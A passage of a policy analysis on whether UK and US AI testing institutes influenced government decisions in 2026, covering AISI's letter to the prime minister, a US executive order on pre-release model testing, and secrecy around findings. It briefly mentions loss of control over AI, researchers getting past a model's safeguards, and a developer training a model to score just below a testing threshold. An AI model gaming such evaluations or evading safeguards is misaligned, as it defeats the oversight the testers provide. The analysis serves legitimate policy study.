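About half of the gaps have a loose counterpart. Transparency, incident reports and independent checks are common ideas that also appear in California's law and the European code, and Byrne had a reason to see his committee's influence in the prime minister's words. More noticeably, Burnham adopted the subjects that governments could discuss as principles and left out those that would most clearly need a British law, such as liability and the power to stop a release.

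His testimony that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" goes further than the press release, and the source of that idea would be easier to trace. If an earlier AISI briefing or a company's proposal contains it, that would be good evidence of where he got it.

### Was the advice instrumental, conceptual or symbolic?

The letter and AISI's advice should be judged separately. A minister might make a decision after talking to advisers, then ask them to put their advice in a letter to read to Parliament. The letter would have played no part in the decision, but the conversations may have caused it. Burnham's office said that he had been talking to AISI "over recent days", so the date of the letter does not show when AISI's advice could have started to influence him.

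#### The case for symbolic use

There is strong evidence that Burnham had made most of his decisions before he received the letter. His G20 pledge and the standards work were more than two months old, and the money and the bill were already in place. In the UN speech where he set out the standards work, he also announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026). Even the new measures, four principles and a Cabinet committee, can hardly have come from the letter, because it arrived on a Sunday and the government had announced them by Monday afternoon. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking.

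He quoted the letter at the hearing where he launched his agenda, arranged for its publication, and praised AISI as "a global asset".

The weakness of this reading is that publishing the letter was also awkward for him. It told the public that nobody knows how to make AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, while MPs were asking why he had no AI law. If he had wanted only a respectable name to cite, he could have asked for something more comfortable. But the letter also supported his call for an international agreement, so he may have thought the awkwardness was worth it.

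#### The case for conceptual use

Burnham's view of AI seems to have changed that autumn. He said he had begun to hear comments "pointing to a change in our posture". He already took the risks seriously in September, when he acknowledged "risks to national security" in the Commons, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports. By the end of November he was talking more specifically about AI development that people no longer direct or fully understand.

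The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already made part of this argument publicly in its October post, where it wrote that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk" and that some risks now emerged while companies were still developing a model. AISI could therefore plausibly have prompted Burnham's new emphasis well before the letter. The companies could have too, and his testimony does not distinguish their influence from AISI's. If he heard the same warning from both, both probably influenced him.

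#### The case for instrumental use

AISI's advice is most likely to have changed the decision to create the Cabinet committee, because the committee was new and gave the prime minister a permanent role in decisions about AI. The advice may also have influenced the timing of Burnham's statement. He could have waited to present his principles at the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Britain was due to take over the presidency, but he presented them two weeks earlier and called the day "the start of a new conversation".

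It remains to be shown that the prime minister would have decided differently without AISI. Many prime ministers would have created a committee and made a statement after an attack took a large department's services offline. A draft plan for the committee from before the attack would suggest that AISI or the companies influenced the decision, especially if the plan covered AI development as well as cyber security. If officials first proposed the committee in the week of the attack, the attack would be the better explanation.

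The letter was therefore very probably symbolic for the G20 pledge, the standards work and the money. AISI's wider advice probably had some conceptual influence, because it was close in time to Burnham's change of emphasis and matched it in content, and his own testimony supports this. It is uncertain whether the advice caused the Cabinet committee or brought forward the statement, and it seems somewhat less likely than not that it was decisive for either.

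This is still more influence than most earlier foresight programmes could document. AISI was also close to the centre of government, which the old Foresight Unit was not. Its directors could write to the prime minister on a Sunday and he could quote them the next day.

### After the letter

Ministers' warnings continued on 2 December, when Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). That advice is about households' access to their money and has little to do with the loss of control that AISI's directors had described.

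By 5 December the government had not said when, or whether, it would introduce a frontier AI bill. The National Cyber Action Plan was due four days later, and AISI had yet to publish the standards it had promised before the Miami meeting. The letter's influence is more likely to show in those standards than in the cyber plan, since they are meant to cover how companies develop frontier AI. Unless Parliament gives AISI the powers that Byrne's committee asked for, it will need an invitation to check whether a company follows the standards, even if other governments welcome them.

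## When politics controls the findings: the United States

A government that receives findings can often decide what its testers examine, which results they publish and who leads them, which is a problem for any theory of influence. Suppose a health minister already wants hospitals to stop buying foreign software. She tells her testers to examine only foreign AI models, publishes the three worst results and then announces a ban. The reports came before the ban, her order cites them and repeats their figures, and her officials truthfully say they read them. The case passes the first five tests of influence, even though her wish for a ban led to the reports.

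CAISI's first report on DeepSeek partly fits this pattern, because the White House had already told the centre to study Chinese models. The Trump administration repealed federal rules on AI but kept the testers. In 2026 it began asking to see the most capable models before release, and within a week it told the testers to stop publishing.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump repealed Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

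The institute survived, perhaps because its agreements were voluntary and it had no regulatory power. In 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre also renegotiated its two existing agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could look for national security risks (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

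Politics had more effect on the centre's leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Burns, most recently of Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The new director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was filling in. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

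### The order of 2 June 2026

Most of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to protect their networks and to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair. The third section covers the testing of AI models and has three parts:

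1. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.
2. Agencies must design a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early.
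3. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though many news reports described them as coming before public release. If those partners get the model three weeks before the public does, the government could see it 51 days before its public release.

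The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part only through the director of NIST, as one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, which some accounts wrongly give as the date of the order. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

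*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed executive order as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences, both in the section on testing.

| Provision | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
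| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licences | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Classified tests | Led by the NSA | NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Not among those consulted | Consulted |

### Three explanations of the reversal

The order was a clear change for an administration that had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". That is a fair description of what happened to Biden's order, but less fair of the testing, which had never stopped. The new order transferred the decision about which models needed review to national security agencies and gave the process the president's formal backing.

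#### CAISI's findings

CAISI's testers could have found something in an unreleased model that alarmed the White House, as they had the access to do so. The voluntary tests in the order also resemble those the centre was already running, and Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order would largely have added coordination to CAISI's existing arrangements. This is some evidence that CAISI's practice influenced the order, but not that its findings did.

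Two White House officials could also have seen the centre's unpublished results while the administration was preparing the order, if a senior Commerce official's account is right. The Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two to help manage the centre in about April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information. They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

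But nobody has publicly linked the order to a particular CAISI result. The drafters left the centre's parent department out of the consultation in May, which would be odd if the centre had supplied their main evidence. They may, however, have valued the findings but distrusted the department.

#### Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos

The timing fits Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview much better. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, met bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, and that by the end of April Cairncross's office had held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the security concerns the model raised. Officials were then considering whether to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

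Journalists who followed the negotiations agree that Mythos prompted the order. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that plans for the order followed the announcement. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said the release of Mythos "changed all of those conversations" within government (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*).

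The order's content also resembles Anthropic's approach to Mythos. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. The order also provides early access for trusted partners, and its threshold covers only the kind of danger that Anthropic had publicised. The resemblance is moderate evidence at best, because giving defenders a head start is common in computer security.

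Anthropic's claims alone may not have been enough to make the White House act. The administration had little reason to trust a company it was fighting in court, and some officials presumably wanted the claims checked. AISI was the only foreign government body to test the model, which suggests that an American body also had access. If that body was CAISI, its private tests may have made the White House willing to act on the company's announcement. This is conjecture, and the bank meeting shows that Bessent, at least, was ready to act on the day of the announcement.

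#### Bargaining among advisers

The administration was divided that spring over whether to review models at all and who should do it. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes Commerce officials opposing national security aides in what one person called a "knife fight". Lawfare reports that Cairncross proposed a testing centre under the director of national intelligence. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not civilian standards bodies, should evaluate models as capable as Mythos. The NSA's role in the order gave the security officials most of what they wanted.

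David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposed the May version, reportedly because he feared that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke to Trump in the day before the cancelled ceremony. Days earlier, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had pushed the other way, urging the president to make testing mandatory.

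Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the 30-day limit and the voluntary terms. It also reports that he and another adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against licensing. The leaked draft already contained the voluntary terms and the clause, so the cancellation did not produce them, although Sacks may have secured them earlier. The cut from 90 days to 30 came afterwards. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, so the 30-day limit looks like a compromise.

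Much of this evidence comes from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute. One of them dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. But Trump's remarks and the changes in the text support the main points.

Anthropic's disclosures very probably explain why Trump signed an order in 2026 at all, since before Mythos he had shown no interest in reviewing models. Bargaining explains the 12-day delay, the shorter access period and probably the NSA's control. It is unknown whether CAISI's findings had no effect or provided the confirmation that persuaded the security officials.

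### The end of public reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for internal use. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to a "whole-of-government effort", but this does not explain why CAISI should pause its public reports.

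Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office (2026)). Both CAISI evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek's models, and he praised them for steering American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. So he defended publication partly because the results suited American policy. A report on the dangers of an American model might get less support in Washington.

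The testing framework also stayed private. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not describe its contents. Trump's order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

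On 4 August, officials briefed a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the officials said they would not release the framework, yet planned a public event to promote it. Firms outside the meeting could hardly judge whether to volunteer for a process they had not seen. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

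At the end of September, Trump said he would officially rename AI "superintelligence" and backed industry self-regulation (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026)). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

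In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Both could happen, and earlier foresight programmes faced the same trade-off between influence and independence.

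| What the administration kept private or moved | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models | National security considerations in general |
| CAISI's reports on models | A pause while agencies carried out the order, according to the Journal's sources |
| The voluntary framework | Unclassified material need not go to everyone |
| Three of the centre's senior officials | Coordination problems with the Commerce Department |

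Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A published benchmark could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and details of a successful attack could help criminals. The case for withholding the framework's confidentiality rules or its criteria for trusted partners is much weaker, because publishing them would do little to help an attacker.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

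The centre may now have more influence than it had in 2025. Its officials are closer to the president's advisers, and the government has a formal process in which test results could decide who gets access to a model and when. But outsiders have lost most of their ways of checking whether the centre's influence has grown.

Suppose that when a finding changes a decision, outsiders notice some trace of that influence in 80% of cases if the testers publish their work, but in only 10% if they don't. Suppose also that there are no false traces. Someone who thinks influence is 50% likely and then finds no trace should lower the estimate to about 17% if the work was published, but only to about 47% if it was kept secret, so the search provides little evidence under secrecy.

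The silence is not evidence of hidden influence either, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret report was decisive or ignored. Most of what becomes public is leaked, and people leak for their own reasons. They may want credit for winning a dispute or, if they lost, to show that their rivals ignored the evidence.

The government's action against Anthropic that June shows how much this matters. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The administration quickly imposed export restrictions. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all users of Fable 5 and a more capable related model, Mythos 5. It restored the models after working with the government to strengthen their security.

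This looks like a clear case of instrumental use, since a finding reached the decision-makers and they acted almost at once. But the finding came from a company, and officials released little about what the researchers had found. Ramkumar said that many security experts who had seen the report thought other models could do some of the same things and that the government had overreacted. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was exceptional or whether officials were more willing to act because the company was Anthropic. The government also reviewed new models from OpenAI and Google that summer, which suggests that its interest went beyond the dispute with Anthropic, but it did not force either company to withdraw a model.

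Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the findings. Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider is in a position to catch errors. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessment would take extra time, and 30 days leaves little room for it.

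Such assessors could establish whether the tests were sound, but not whether anyone had acted on the results. Someone with security clearance would have to check that by comparing the dates of CAISI's internal reports with drafts of the order and records of later decisions about particular models. Congress's intelligence committees are the most obvious candidates. They could publish their conclusion without releasing the underlying tests, but the public would then have to trust the committees instead of the White House.
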